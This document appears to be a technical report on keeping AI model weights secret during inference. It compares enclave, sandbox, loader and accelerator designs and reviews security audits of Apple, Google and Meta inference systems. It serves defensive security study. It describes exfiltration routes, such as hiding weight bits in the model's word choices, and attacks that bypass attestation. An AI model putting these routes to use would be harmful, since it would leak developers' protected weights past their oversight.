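The evidence for removing code is strongest for features that a deployment doesn't use. Three of the recent vLLM flaws were in such features: the optional component for moving data between servers, support for specially built input in place of text, and support for video input. A developer serving a text-only model who had deleted these features would have avoided all three flaws without anyone having to find them.

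Removing unused code can also make it more practical to read the rest. If each of the 873,000 functions in the vLLM test has 25 lines of source, which is only a guess, the original libraries have about 22 million lines. One reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 73 years to read them. The 61,000 functions left after removal would have about 1.5 million lines, which would take the same reviewer five years, or a team of ten six months.

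Those five years of review would not cover Linux, the GPU kernels or any of the Python code. Negativa-ML only edits shared libraries, but much of vLLM is Python, and the faulty logging routine in the earlier example could easily be a Python function. The 61,000 functions also include some from cuBLAS and other closed libraries, whose source is not available to review.

The tool keeps the functions that run when the server answers a request, which load the weights, encrypt them for the GPU, multiply them and send out the results. A flaw in an unused image-processing function was less dangerous to begin with, so a 93% cut in functions reduces the risk to the weights by less than 93%, perhaps by much less.

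GPU firmware is out of reach of these methods altogether, because a trimmed version would fail the H100's signature check.

### Code that runs too rarely to record

Profiling records only the code that runs during the test. For Llama 2, Zhang and Ali-Eldin gave vLLM a single manual input with a batch size of one, then checked the edited libraries by running the same workload again. This shows that the tool doesn't damage the code it is meant to keep. But it is weak evidence of how the libraries would behave on a production server, which combines many users' requests and sometimes runs out of memory, drops connections or receives malformed input.

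A server that called an erased function would most likely crash. An outsider who found a request that triggers this could repeatedly crash the service, which threatens its availability but not directly the weights. A crash could also expose the weights if the system then saves a copy of the program's memory, as many do by default, so developers should turn that off in the guest before erasing functions.

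Developers can record a broader workload, with long prompts, simultaneous users and deliberate errors, but each addition means keeping more code. They also have to repeat the recording when the model changes. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared what Llama 2 and four other workloads used in PyTorch's core GPU library. About 75% of the CPU functions used by either workload in a pair were common to both, but only 7% or 8% of the GPU kernels were. The other workloads ran an image classifier and a translation model, so two large language models would probably have more in common. The nine models on the A100 server gave almost identical totals, but the kernels could still have differed.

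Recording, locating and erasing took 713 seconds for vLLM, so a developer could repeat the process for every release. Most of the effort goes into choosing a good test workload.

A saboteur would also hide a planted flaw in a rare path, so profiling's tendency to miss such paths helps the approvers. If the logging routine were a separate compiled function that only an odd request triggers, it would not run during the test, and the tool would erase it even if no one had noticed it. But the tool keeps or erases whole functions, so a saboteur who knows this can put the routine inside a function that every request uses. The saboteur can also make the routine run harmlessly during the recording.

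### Editing a vendor's binaries

When an engineer erases part of cuBLAS, the file no longer matches the one NVIDIA published, so the approvers can't check it against NVIDIA's hash. If the server misbehaves, NVIDIA can reasonably blame the edit. Zhang and Ali-Eldin, citing a 2024 comparison, write that tools for debloating binaries are generally unreliable, and they developed the method behind Negativa-ML partly to fix that. Their tests found no change in output, but those are the only tests of the tool reported here. The tool also relies on an undocumented file format that NVIDIA could change in any release.

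A short program could check that every byte of the edited file is either the original byte or zero, as it should be if Negativa-ML only erases code. Approvers would then not have to trust the tool to add nothing. The check would need a little more work wherever the tool adjusts the file's layout to keep memory addresses valid. It also would not show that the erased code was unnecessary. Running zeroed code is not harmless, and an erased function might have been a safety check.

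Tools that prepare the image also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about enclave tools that developers had downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. A debloating tool would be part of the same build environment.

A system can block access to unused functions instead of removing them. *GPU Support* describes how gVisor, Google's system for isolating containers, does this with NVIDIA's driver. By default a container can use only the driver's compute and utility functions, and an administrator has to allow graphics or video explicitly. The driver file is unchanged, so in an enclave the blocked code would still be present, and the approvers would have to trust whatever does the blocking.

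Approvers can also leave the libraries intact and use the recording to review only the functions that ran. This saves most of the review time that erasing the unused code would save, and the libraries still match the vendor's hashes. An intruder who has taken control of the server could still use the unused functions, but could already read the weights in the server's memory.

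## Keeping most of the stack away from the weights

Removing unused code shortens the stack, but the remaining code has the same access to the weights. The argument against relying on approval is based on the claim that any code running where the weights are in plaintext can leak them. To leak them, a program has to read them and get them to someone outside the enclave. A design can stop most of the stack from doing at least one of these.

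Some programs can do their job without the weights, or with only ciphertext. Programs that need the plaintext can instead be confined, so that a smaller component controls everything they can send out. A confined inference server can read every weight, but it has no easy way to pass them on if it cannot open a network connection, write to a disk or reach memory that the host can read.

When the inference server is confined, the approvers rely on the confining component to keep the weights secret, so they no longer need to show that the server does. They do have to review that component, its settings, any connection it leaves open, and whatever runs beneath it with more privilege, such as the guest's kernel. They should also assume that the confined code is hostile, as Pvote's reviewers assumed its authors were.

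Such suspicious review is practical only if the component is small and rarely changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed program for loading and running models could serve many models and might not need frequent changes. vLLM and PyTorch change often, so moving them out of the TCB would spare approvers both the initial review and the review of each update.

### A sandbox around the inference server

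Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, uses confinement in Continuum, its system for serving AI models. Continuum's inference code comes from outside projects such as vLLM and Triton, which update it often. The company says that including this code in attestation and reviewing it regularly would be impractical, so it does neither.

Each Continuum server is a CVM running a minimal, unchangeable version of Linux that Edgeless Systems includes in attestation. The inference server runs inside gVisor, which handles its system calls in a separate program instead of passing them straight to Linux. The inference server can communicate only with the GPU and a proxy that encrypts network traffic. Privatemode, a service from the same company, uses the same kind of sandbox. The user's software encrypts the prompt, the CVM decrypts it for processing, and the answer goes back encrypted.

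If the sandbox works, the TCB no longer includes the inference server, PyTorch, the Python packages or the CUDA libraries. It still includes the guest's Linux kernel, NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver and the closed GPU firmware, and it now also includes gVisor, the encryption proxy and their configuration. The faulty logging routine from the earlier example could still run, but it could not send its log anywhere, so the approvers would not have to find the faulty routine.

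Edgeless Systems designed the sandbox to protect users' data, and even its page on protecting model weights describes the sandbox as preventing leaks of user data. This matters because it is safe to send users their own data but not the weights. The proxy encrypts whatever the server gives it and sends it to the customer, who may be trying to steal the weights. The encryption would also hide stolen weights from anyone monitoring the network.

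The connection to the GPU may be another way for the weights to leak. On the H100, the CUDA driver inside the inference process appears to encrypt data itself and put it in a staging buffer that the host can read. A malicious server might skip the encryption and write plaintext weights there. gVisor handles system calls, but a program doesn't need one to write to a buffer it can already access. Edgeless Systems states that the code cannot leak user data to unprotected memory, so approvers should ask how Continuum prevents this.

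The sandboxed server also has to send requests to NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver. If it could trigger driver bugs like those Quarkslab found, the sandbox would no longer confine it. gVisor blocks driver functions that the server doesn't need, but running a model still requires many others.

Leaving the inference code out of attestation also makes security depend more on the sandbox, since someone who controls the deployment can replace the server with one written to leak the weights. A developer could avoid this by both measuring and sandboxing the inference code. Hashing a file requires no review, and the hash would at least limit an attacker to flaws in the version that the developer approved.

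### Separate enclaves for separate jobs

Serving a model involves holding the decryption key, handling requests and running the model, but only running the model requires the weights. A developer can put each job in its own enclave so that a flaw in the code for one job doesn't expose everything.

Anthropic splits its service into an API server, which turns prompts into tokens and handles most of the logic of a request, and a separate inference server, which runs the model. Both process users' data, but only the inference server receives the weights. The API server is therefore in the TCB for users' data but not for the weights.

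This separation would have helped with the vLLM flaw that a crafted video could trigger, if the developer had put video decoding in the request enclave. An attacker who took over that enclave would find no weights there. They could still send malicious messages to the enclave that runs the model, so the code that reads those messages needs careful review, but the messages are lists of token numbers, which are much easier to check than a video file.

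The enclave that holds the key is also a small target, because the model enclave needs the key only at startup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for risky models the key service could stay offline until the model enclave starts. RAND's top two security levels in effect require the key service to run inside an enclave. But some current CVMs have no persistent storage, so a key service inside one has to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory.

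Even with a separate key enclave, the wrong people might get the key from inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that runs the model. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a root shell inside a CVM and read its secrets. Their system therefore gives the key to a particular program instead of the whole machine. A guest kernel module hashes the running program and signs the result. A service in its own enclave checks this hash, along with the attestations of the CVM and the GPU, before it sends the key. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, which would otherwise let the administrator copy the program's memory.

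This means the developer no longer has to trust the administrator, but it removes hardly any code from the TCB. The TCB still includes the guest's kernel, the GPU driver and the whole inference program, and it now also includes the new module and key service. The protection also depends on the kernel blocking every method that root could use to read another program's memory, which the approvers would need to check. The researchers measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary CVM when serving an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one NVIDIA H200.

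### Anthropic's small loader

Anthropic is also working on a way to divide the inference server itself. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts data and sends it to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), starts computations there, and returns the encrypted results. The rest of the inference server is untrusted and sends requests to the loader as if it were an ordinary accelerator.

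The loader accepts only reviewed programs that the company's build server has signed. This removes most of the inference server from the TCB, including code that changes often. The TCB includes the loader, the build server and the key server, along with the signed accelerator programs, which handle plaintext weights.

The untrusted server still decides which of these programs to run and in what order, which allows the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues describe. For example, an approved program might copy blocks of memory to move intermediate results. If the server could point that program at the weights and then run another approved program that returns the copied block as an answer, it could extract the weights. The loader therefore has to check each program's signature and control which memory the program can read and return.

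Anthropic's version also adds a large component to the TCB, the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines). When Anthropic described its design in June 2025, the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so the company planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data center. This could be a reasonable trade for a developer that worries more about its own staff than about its cloud provider, but it gives up the protection against a malicious host that a CVM is supposed to offer.

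### Decrypting only on the accelerator

If only the accelerator can get the decryption key, the CPU just forwards ciphertext. The CPU then needs no enclave, and nobody has to review PyTorch or Linux to protect the weights.

Graviton, an early research design (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), partly achieved this separation. Normally the GPU driver controls the tables that determine which program can use which part of GPU memory, so a compromised driver can give a malicious program access to another program's data. *Graviton* proposed letting the driver choose where data should go but having a processor on the GPU change the tables. That processor records who owns each page of memory and refuses any request that would expose a protected page.

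Graviton adds ownership checks to the GPU, and the application and GPU encrypt data and commands with a shared key. This removes the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor from the TCB but adds the ownership checks. The application and a modified CUDA runtime remain in the TCB, running in a CPU enclave that holds the keys. For a language model, the application would include PyTorch and the inference server, which change the most. Graviton would therefore protect the weights from the driver but not from that code.

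Graviton also needs new hardware. An emulation on NVIDIA Titan GPUs, using an open-source driver and runtime, ran 17% to 33% slower, mostly because of encryption.

Ascend-CC, a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A AI chip, comes much closer to a blind CPU. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, treat the entire host as hostile and trust only the chip. A request works as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operators (small programs like GPU kernels) with a key shared with the chip.
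2. The host copies the encrypted files to the chip's memory and asks the chip to run the model.
3. The chip's firmware removes the host's access to that memory.
4. The firmware checks the operators and their order against codes that only holders of the right keys can compute.
5. If the checks pass, the chip decrypts the weights in place and runs the model.
6. The chip encrypts the answer with the user's key and only then lets the host read it.

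The check in step 4 matters because the host still decides what work to send to the chip. Without the check, the host could add a task that copies some of the weights into the answer. The host also chooses the address where the answer goes, so it could give the address of the weights. To prevent this, the firmware tracks which memory holds data sent by the host and refuses to copy any of it back.

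The TCB no longer includes the host's operating system, the driver or PyTorch. It still includes the chip's firmware, which contains a minimal Linux kernel, a task scheduler and a memory manager. It also includes the new encryption and checking code, the operators, and the tools that compile the operators. If an engineer got a malicious operator approved, the chip would run it because its signature was valid, and the operator could copy weights into the answer.

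Dhar and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion weights on a single chip, with one request at a time, and generally saw slowdowns below 0.1% for the Llama models. A frontier model needs many chips, so the links between them would need protection too. A busy server also regroups requests as it runs, which might make it harder to check the order of operators in advance.

Several of the researchers worked for Huawei, and the team modified the chip's firmware to add these protections. An AI developer could not do this alone, because the chip rejects firmware its manufacturer has not signed. Only a chip maker can offer accelerator-only decryption, and its customers have to trust the firmware that implements it.

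### Checking GPU programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a research system for AMD GPUs, keeps the driver but removes the need to trust it. It adds a validator program that examines the machine code of each GPU kernel when an application loads it, so the compiler is no longer in the TCB either.

GPU kernels suit this kind of analysis because they tend to calculate memory addresses in regular patterns. Suppose a kernel fills an array using 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. The thread's position determines where it writes, so all the writes fall within 131,072 bytes of the starting address. The validator can calculate this bound without running the kernel. At each launch, Honeycomb checks that the starting address leaves enough room.

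The validator also ensures that a kernel does not read leftover GPU register values or jump to unexpected instructions. It cannot validate an address that the kernel reads from memory, so the developer has to add a check that runs with the kernel. The language model BERT and an image classifier needed no such checks, but training a small GPT model needed 44. Validating the 73 kernels used in that training took 162 milliseconds.

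Two other components, called security monitors, control the software around the GPU. One runs in the application's CVM with more privilege than the CVM's Linux kernel. It starts only validated GPU kernels and encrypts data travelling to and from the GPU. The other runs beneath the GPU driver, in a separate virtual machine, and intercepts the driver's commands. It records which application owns each page of GPU memory, so a malicious driver cannot give one application's data to another. While building these checks, the researchers found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which the driver's developers have fixed.

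Mai and colleagues count about 82,000 lines of code in Honeycomb's TCB, of which 51,000 are Rust's standard runtime. The relevant parts of Linux and AMD's driver have 1.5 million lines, and AMD's user-mode software adds another 0.4 million. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read Honeycomb's code in a little over three months, compared with more than six years for the code it replaces.

Those numbers count the code an application must trust to be safe from other software, not the application itself. If that application is vLLM with plaintext weights in memory, the approvers also have to count vLLM, PyTorch and probably the Linux kernel that runs with them in the CVM. Getting the total near 82,000 lines would require combining Honeycomb with a sandbox or a small loader.

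The validator also checks where a kernel reads and writes but not why. A kernel that copied weights into the answer could pass, because both are in the application's private memory. Mai and colleagues designed Honeycomb to separate applications that distrust each other, and the check is sufficient for that purpose. Their prototype used a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and the virtual machine containing the driver ran without the memory encryption that the design calls for.

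### What NVIDIA's GPUs allow

NVIDIA's confidential computing does not support accelerator-only decryption of the kind in Ascend-CC. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the key-release service sends the model key to the CVM, where the inference server runs. NVIDIA requires anything with access to plaintext weights to be inside the attested boundary.

The CVM also controls the GPU through the driver. Gu and colleagues found that the driver loads the GPU's firmware, and the magazine ACM Queue explains that it also moves data, starts computations and collects the results. Sending the weight key straight to the GPU would therefore not be enough, because a malicious driver could still make the GPU copy the decrypted weights out, unless the GPU checked the commands it received, as Ascend-CC does.

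On Blackwell, the weights are still in the CPU's protected memory before they reach the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a CVM whose protection extends to the GPUs, with encryption on the links between the CPU and the GPUs and among the GPUs.

NVIDIA's white paper on both generations covers letting the GPU access the CVM's memory directly instead of through staging buffers. Direct access would close one possible leak, because a sandboxed server would no longer need to write to memory that the host can read. But the weights would still pass through the CVM in plaintext.

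Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the enclave to a whole rack of processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that customers can move any model into an enclave on Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell or Rubin without changing their code. This suggests that existing software that holds plaintext weights in the CVM also works on Rubin. It's unclear whether Rubin also has a mode in which only the GPU gets the weight key.

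| Design | Leaves the TCB for weights | Enters the TCB | Stays in the TCB | Works with today's NVIDIA GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, as in Continuum | inference server, PyTorch, Python packages, CUDA libraries | gVisor, encryption proxy | guest kernel, NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, GPU firmware | yes |
| Separate enclaves with a small loader, as at Anthropic | request handling, most of the inference server | loader, build server, checks on each request | driver, CUDA software used by the loader, GPU kernels, GPU firmware | yes, if the driver runs alongside the loader |
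| Graviton | driver, operating system, hypervisor | ownership checks on the GPU | inference server, PyTorch, CUDA runtime | no, needs new hardware |
| Ascend-CC | all software on the host | encryption and checks in the chip's firmware | rest of the firmware, operators | no, needs new firmware from NVIDIA |
| Honeycomb | GPU driver, compiler, operating system outside the application's CVM | validator, two monitors | the application and probably its guest kernel, GPU firmware | no, the prototype supports one AMD GPU |

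A developer using NVIDIA GPUs can combine the two designs that work today. It could handle requests in one enclave, run the model in another with a small guest operating system, and sandbox whatever part of the inference server remains in the second enclave. The approvers would still have to vouch for a Linux kernel, NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver and the firmware. If a trusted loader calls the CUDA user-mode driver, they would have to vouch for that too.

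### Answers as a way out

Even a perfectly confined inference server has to send out the model's answers. A malicious server can put pieces of the weights in those answers, and an accomplice can collect them as an ordinary customer. If the server returned strings of meaningless characters, someone might notice. It could instead choose between two equally suitable next words depending on the next bit of the weights. The answer would read normally, but an accomplice who knew the rule could recover the bits.

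The time needed to steal a model this way is:

time = weight size ÷ (leak rate per server × number of servers)

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and one server leaks 10 kB a second. Leaking all the weights would take about 3.2 years. If 1,000 servers each leaked a different part at the same rate, it would take about 28 hours.

| Leak rate per server | 1 server | 1,000 servers | 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
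| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 300 bytes/s | 106 years | 39 days | 3.9 days |
| 10 bytes/s | 3,200 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

The rate in the top row is roughly 2,500 tokens a second of ordinary English text, so leaking that fast would take up most of a busy server's output. The middle row is about what the same server could leak by hiding one bit in each token. A thief may also accept a rounded copy of the weights that is half or a quarter the size, which shortens every time in the table by the same factor.

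A limit that looks strict for one server can be too loose for a large service. To make the theft of 1 TB take five years across 1,000 servers, the developer would have to limit each server's leak to about 6 bytes a second. It can't cap all output at that rate, because each server could then send only one or two tokens a second.

Limiting how much each customer receives works better. At 100 MB of text a day, which is far more than most people could use, one customer would need 27 years to receive 1 TB. But a thief with 1,000 accounts would need only ten days, so the developer also has to detect accounts that are being used together. An employee who can read the stored answers of all customers doesn't need any accounts, so the developer must strictly limit access to those records too.

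A component outside the confined server has to count the server's output, because the server can't be trusted to do it. The proxy on each machine handles only that machine's traffic, so a limit for the whole fleet needs a central counter, which joins the TCB because a fault in it could let the weights out. The developer could also rerun a random sample of requests on a separate, more trusted server and compare the answers. This only works if both servers make the same random choices and their arithmetic agrees closely enough.

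Information can also leak through the length of an answer or the time it takes. Volos and colleagues, Mai and colleagues, and Dhar and colleagues all treat timing and similar side channels as out of scope. Dhar and colleagues also exclude attempts to reconstruct a model by asking it many questions, though such attacks need no malicious code.

Anthropic has announced limits of this kind without publishing numbers. It says it may add "an additional layer of egress bandwidth limitations" to servers that hold plaintext weights, and refers to security measures it had already activated for its more capable models. It is also considering having the loader refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier has signed the request. A bandwidth limit could stop someone from copying the whole weight file at full speed, but a slow leak hidden in normal answers might stay below it. Outsiders cannot calculate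 how long such a leak would take without knowing the allowed rate and the number of servers.

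## Purpose-built inference systems and what auditors examined

Anthropic's loader is early research, but Apple, Google and Meta already run inference systems designed to keep their own administrators from seeing what happens inside. The systems are meant to protect users' data, such as private messages that a phone sends to be summarized. They depend on attestation and on servers that insiders cannot open, as a developer protecting weights would, and two of the three use NVIDIA GPUs. Security companies have published reviews of some of this work.

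### Two secrets in one enclave

User data and weights are both secret and sit in the same memory. A prompt is small, belongs to one person and needs to be in the enclave for only a few seconds, while the weights are large, stay in memory as long as the server runs, and are the same on every server that runs the model.

Some standard protections for user data do nothing for weights. Wiping memory after each request leaves little user data for a later intruder to find, but the weights have to stay on the server for the next request. A relay that hides who sent a request stops an attacker from steering a chosen person's messages to a server he has broken into, but someone stealing weights can take them from any server that holds them.

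A phone encrypts the prompt before sending it, so the company never needs to hold it in plaintext outside an enclave. The developer, however, trained the model and had plaintext weights before any inference enclave started. Keeping the weights from its own staff requires controls on training and storage that a user's privacy does not depend on.

Evidence about attestation, the guest image or the enclave's settings helps auditors assess the protection of both secrets, since an intruder in the CVM can read both. Evidence that a server does not retain prompts helps them assess only the protection of the prompts.

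### Apple's own stack, and then NVIDIA's

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too complex for the models on its devices. The original version runs on Apple's own chips, with an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS and machine-learning software that Apple wrote in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors. The servers have no remote shell for administrators and no general-purpose logging. Only records in formats that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. This rule would block the logging routine from the earlier example, unless someone got approval for a format with room for slices of the weights.

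Apple publishes the software images that PCC servers run, and its devices refuse to send data to a server running anything else. It has released source code for only some components. *OpenPcc*, a paper about an open system of the same kind, concludes that outsiders can confirm which program Apple runs but cannot rebuild it from source. *PCC* (2024), a commentary published soon after the launch by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that a wholly custom and proprietary stack makes outside audits much harder.

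In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with confidential-computing features, and Google's Titan security chip. They run Apple's most demanding models, which draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell. Apple continues to run its own servers in parallel (InfoQ, 2026).

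Apple, which has the most complete stack of its own, has added NVIDIA's, including its closed GPU firmware. It probably also needs NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries, though its announcement names neither the guest operating system nor the inference server. Apple's reason for adding NVIDIA could be a shortage of suitable Apple hardware as easily as a technical limit. A developer who builds its own chips and operating system to avoid the usual GPU software may still end up using NVIDIA for some of its largest jobs, as Apple has.

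Apple does not claim that the new version has a small TCB. It counts everything from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application as trusted, because it doesn't want to rely on confidential computing alone against an attacker with privileged access to the host. It then limits what a flaw in any one part can do:

- A dedicated process does the first parsing of network data for each request.
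- The shared inference software restarts after a short time, which removes an intruder who has not found a way to stay.
- A separate CVM, which receives no outside input, holds the attested keys.
- For parts that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key is not enough.
- A public-style ledger, to which Apple can add entries but not change them, lists all the Google hardware in the fleet.

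Most of this would also help protect weights. Restarting the software would help least, because the new copy loads the same weights and an intruder who has found a flaw can use it again.

Apple promises to publish all the binaries for the Google servers, along with research tools and access to live machines through its bounty program. Outsiders could then use AI models to examine the closed parts of the image, which Quesma's tests suggest is already worthwhile. A developer protecting its model weights could adopt the same policy, but its inference code may reveal how its model works, which is also a secret. Outside researchers choose what to examine, so publication doesn't establish a defined scope or number of review days to compare with the size of the code.

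### What 100 days covered at Google

Google's Private AI Compute does have such figures. Google announced the system in November 2025 and promised in *Private AI Compute* that no one else could access a user's personal data, "not even Google". It had hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the review in unusual detail.

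A phone's request first reaches a front-end server, which passes it to an orchestration server. That server chooses a machine with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to run the model. A safety server then filters the answer. The front-end, orchestration and safety servers run in enclaves on ordinary processors, while the model runs on what Google calls its Hardened TPU Platform. Google allows no shell access on that platform, according to The Hacker News (2025).

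Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the program:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Review of the overall architecture | 21 |
| Oak Session (an open-source library for encrypted, attested connections), and attestation and encryption between servers | 20 |
| Source code of the front-end server, the relay that hides users' addresses, the log of approved programs, crash dumps, outbound connections | 44 |
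| Writing and reviewing the public report | 15 |

The scope left out the AMD-based enclave platform, the phone apps, and the implementation of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. In their detailed work, the consultants also didn't read the source of the program that runs the model, or the TPU firmware. They saw these parts in the architecture review and checked some settings around them. In a system for protecting weights, these parts would be among the first things to read.

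The consultants reported 11 findings: three of medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and Google is fixing both. The third would let someone who can compare the timing of requests work out who sent a particular request. Google called this risk theoretical because the system has enough users to hide any individual, though the consultants understood that a fix was in development.

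Some of the most useful remarks for approvers did not count as findings. For example, one function in Oak Session checks that each successful attestation belongs to the current connection, but it also reports success when there are no successful attestations. The consultants called the function fragile because it relies on other code to prevent that situation, and they suggested that it fail instead. A reviewer who trusts the surrounding code would probably approve the function.

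### Logs, connections and the limits of an outside review

The consultants also examined crash dumps and error output, a case close to the logging example. Google had disabled crash dumps, which copy a failed program's memory to a file, in the three programs that handle users' data. The consultants lacked permission to test this themselves, so Google crashed the programs while sharing its screen and showed that no dump appeared. Developers could still see the programs' error output, so the consultants asked Google to demonstrate that private data never gets into it.

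Google answered that its software tags any processing that involves user data, and that the tag makes the logging system remove everything except fixed text written in the source code. It said this redaction could fail if someone deliberately circumvented it or changed the configuration, or if it had a bug. Google relies on code review to detect the first two problems and on automated tests to detect the third.

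Redacting tagged data protects prompts well but may not protect weights. As Google describes it, the tag follows user data. A routine that logged part of a weight file during server startup would handle no user data, so the redaction might never apply. The remaining defense would be a colleague reviewing the change, and in *Less is More* only 3% of developers without security instructions noticed the harder of two flaws.

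Anderson and colleagues then did what they call a light-touch review of the lists that control which other services Google's programs may call. The lists had more than 370 entries across the front-end, orchestration and model-serving programs, and the consultants looked for services that might affect privacy. A reviewer worried about model weights would need to check other things, such as whether each service accepts large amounts of data and who can read the data afterwards. The lists offer little protection against sabotage. Google's team acknowledges that they are not designed to stop a malicious program, which can ignore them.

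Google's approvers can use Borg Prime, which coordinates programs across Google's network. It checks each server's attestation and issues a signed token that other servers accept. A service called Keystore will use the front-end server's private key only for a program with a valid token. This resembles key release for weights, with Borg Prime in place of the key management system.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection from a rogue administrator but not from Google as a whole, which could have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to an altered server. That contradicts the "not even Google" claim, though the consultants say no commercially reasonable design would avoid this weakness. It matters less to a developer protecting its own weights, which is worried about individual employees rather than itself. The developer would need to know how many people must cooperate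 to change what Borg Prime accepts. The consultants write that Google's procedures stop any single insider, but they did not review Borg Prime in detail.

Google writes in its technical brief that an external auditor has validated that the system's design meets strict privacy and security guidelines. That claim covers only the design, which matters given the exclusions. Outsiders could not repeat the check because Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves, and an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to trace a hash to its source. Google has promised to open more of the code and binaries to inspection and to expand its rewards for researchers.

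Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a page about a different Google audit, lists a September 2026 audit of Private AI Compute titled "Secure Server-Side Memory". The title suggests that Google is adding a way to keep some user data between requests. The 2025 design required servers never to write user data to disk and to hold it in memory as briefly as possible, so this would substantially change what an auditor has to check.

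### What went wrong at the edge of Meta's enclave

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Meta bars remote shell access, even from the host machine. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues from 12 weeks of effort: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

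The first six issues on the list concern users' privacy, such as ways a malicious server could identify a user or single out people in one region. These don't matter to someone trying to steal model weights, but several of the more severe issues on the list would matter a great deal, because they let a hostile host bypass attestation.

One flaw was that Meta's client accepted the version number that AMD's firmware reported for itself in the attestation. Researchers have published ways to extract keys from older versions, so an attacker could run a vulnerable version that reported a newer number. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the client now checks the version against a certificate that AMD signs for the processor, which compromised firmware can't forge, and rejects any version below a minimum that Meta sets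 in WhatsApp's source code.

Meta's attestations also had no timestamp or random value chosen by the client, so clients couldn't tell an old attestation from a new one. An attacker who once extracted a server's private key could keep presenting the matching attestation indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this. The same mistake would be serious in key release, because if the KMS accepted an old attestation, it would encrypt the weight key with a public key whose private half the attacker already had.

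A third-party summary of *What we learned* gives two more high-severity cases:

- The CVM loaded some configuration after the hardware had measured it. Someone who controlled that configuration could set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes a program load an extra library before its others. The extra library could then read the program's memory, while the attestation stayed correct.
- Attestation left out the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to tell the guest what hardware it has. A malicious host could describe a fake device and use it to read the guest's memory.

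These attacks would have exposed weights as easily as messages. Gu and colleagues similarly substituted an altered OpenSSL to see what NVIDIA's closed driver encrypts. None of the four flaws was in the model code, and an approver who had read all of vLLM and PyTorch would not have found them.

Meta's audit found eight high-severity issues and Google's found none, but this is not evidence that Google's enclave platform and attestation are safer. The four flaws just described are in that layer, and Google's auditors had to leave out the AMD platform.

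Meta's auditors also rated its lack of reproducible builds as high severity, since changing a single instruction could be enough to plant a backdoor that outsiders could not feasibly detect. Meta had made only partial progress on this by late 2025. It commissioned a second review, listed in NCC Group's *Reports* as a 2025 report on WhatsApp's message summarization service.

### Days of effort against lines of code

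The published accounts give no line counts, so readers cannot calculate how much effort the auditors spent per line of code. The total effort still limits how much they could have read. A reviewer who reads for 1,500 hours a year, or about six hours a working day, covers about 1,200 lines a day at the guideline speed of 200 lines an hour.

The two detailed stages of the Google review took 64 person-days, enough to read about 77,000 lines if the consultants had done nothing else. The twelve weeks at Meta amount to 60 working days, enough for 72,000 lines. Each is less than 1% of the 10-million-line stack in the earlier example. The auditors actually covered less, because they also studied documents, tested configurations and wrote up their findings. Anderson and colleagues found Google's code complex, written in several languages, and hard to follow where code in one language called code in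 another.

The auditors sensibly spent their 12 weeks on the small programs at the edges. They praised Google's front-end server for doing no more than it had to, and they could read all of it. Code review works on components this small, and both audits found real problems. In the same time, they could have reviewed only a sample of the operating system, the drivers and the model runtime, so the general limits of audits and sampling would have applied.

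### Open systems that wrap the usual stack

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, uses vLLM unmodified. Its main addition, Modelwrap, proves which weights a server has loaded. The ordinary boot measurement can't do this, because the server reads the weights from disk after booting.

Tinfoil (2026) explains the method:

1. A tool divides the weight files into blocks of 4 KB and computes a 32-byte hash of each.
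2. It groups the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root.
3. Tinfoil puts the root in the settings that the guest's kernel receives at startup, which the hardware includes in its measurement.
4. Whenever vLLM reads a block, dm-verity checks it against the root, and the read fails if anything differs.

A 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes adds 0.8% to the size of the files for any model. The method works for any large file that never changes, so a developer could use it to include a PyTorch container in the boot measurement too. That would extend attestation to the containers in designs where it covers the guest but not its containers.

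Modelwrap shows that nobody has altered the weights, but it does not hide them. Tinfoil's customers mostly want to know they are getting the model they asked for, and many of those models are public. A customer with a private model can also encrypt the disk and give the key only to an attested enclave, which keeps the weights from Tinfoil. But the customer's own staff still build the disk image from plaintext weights, and unmodified vLLM reads them.

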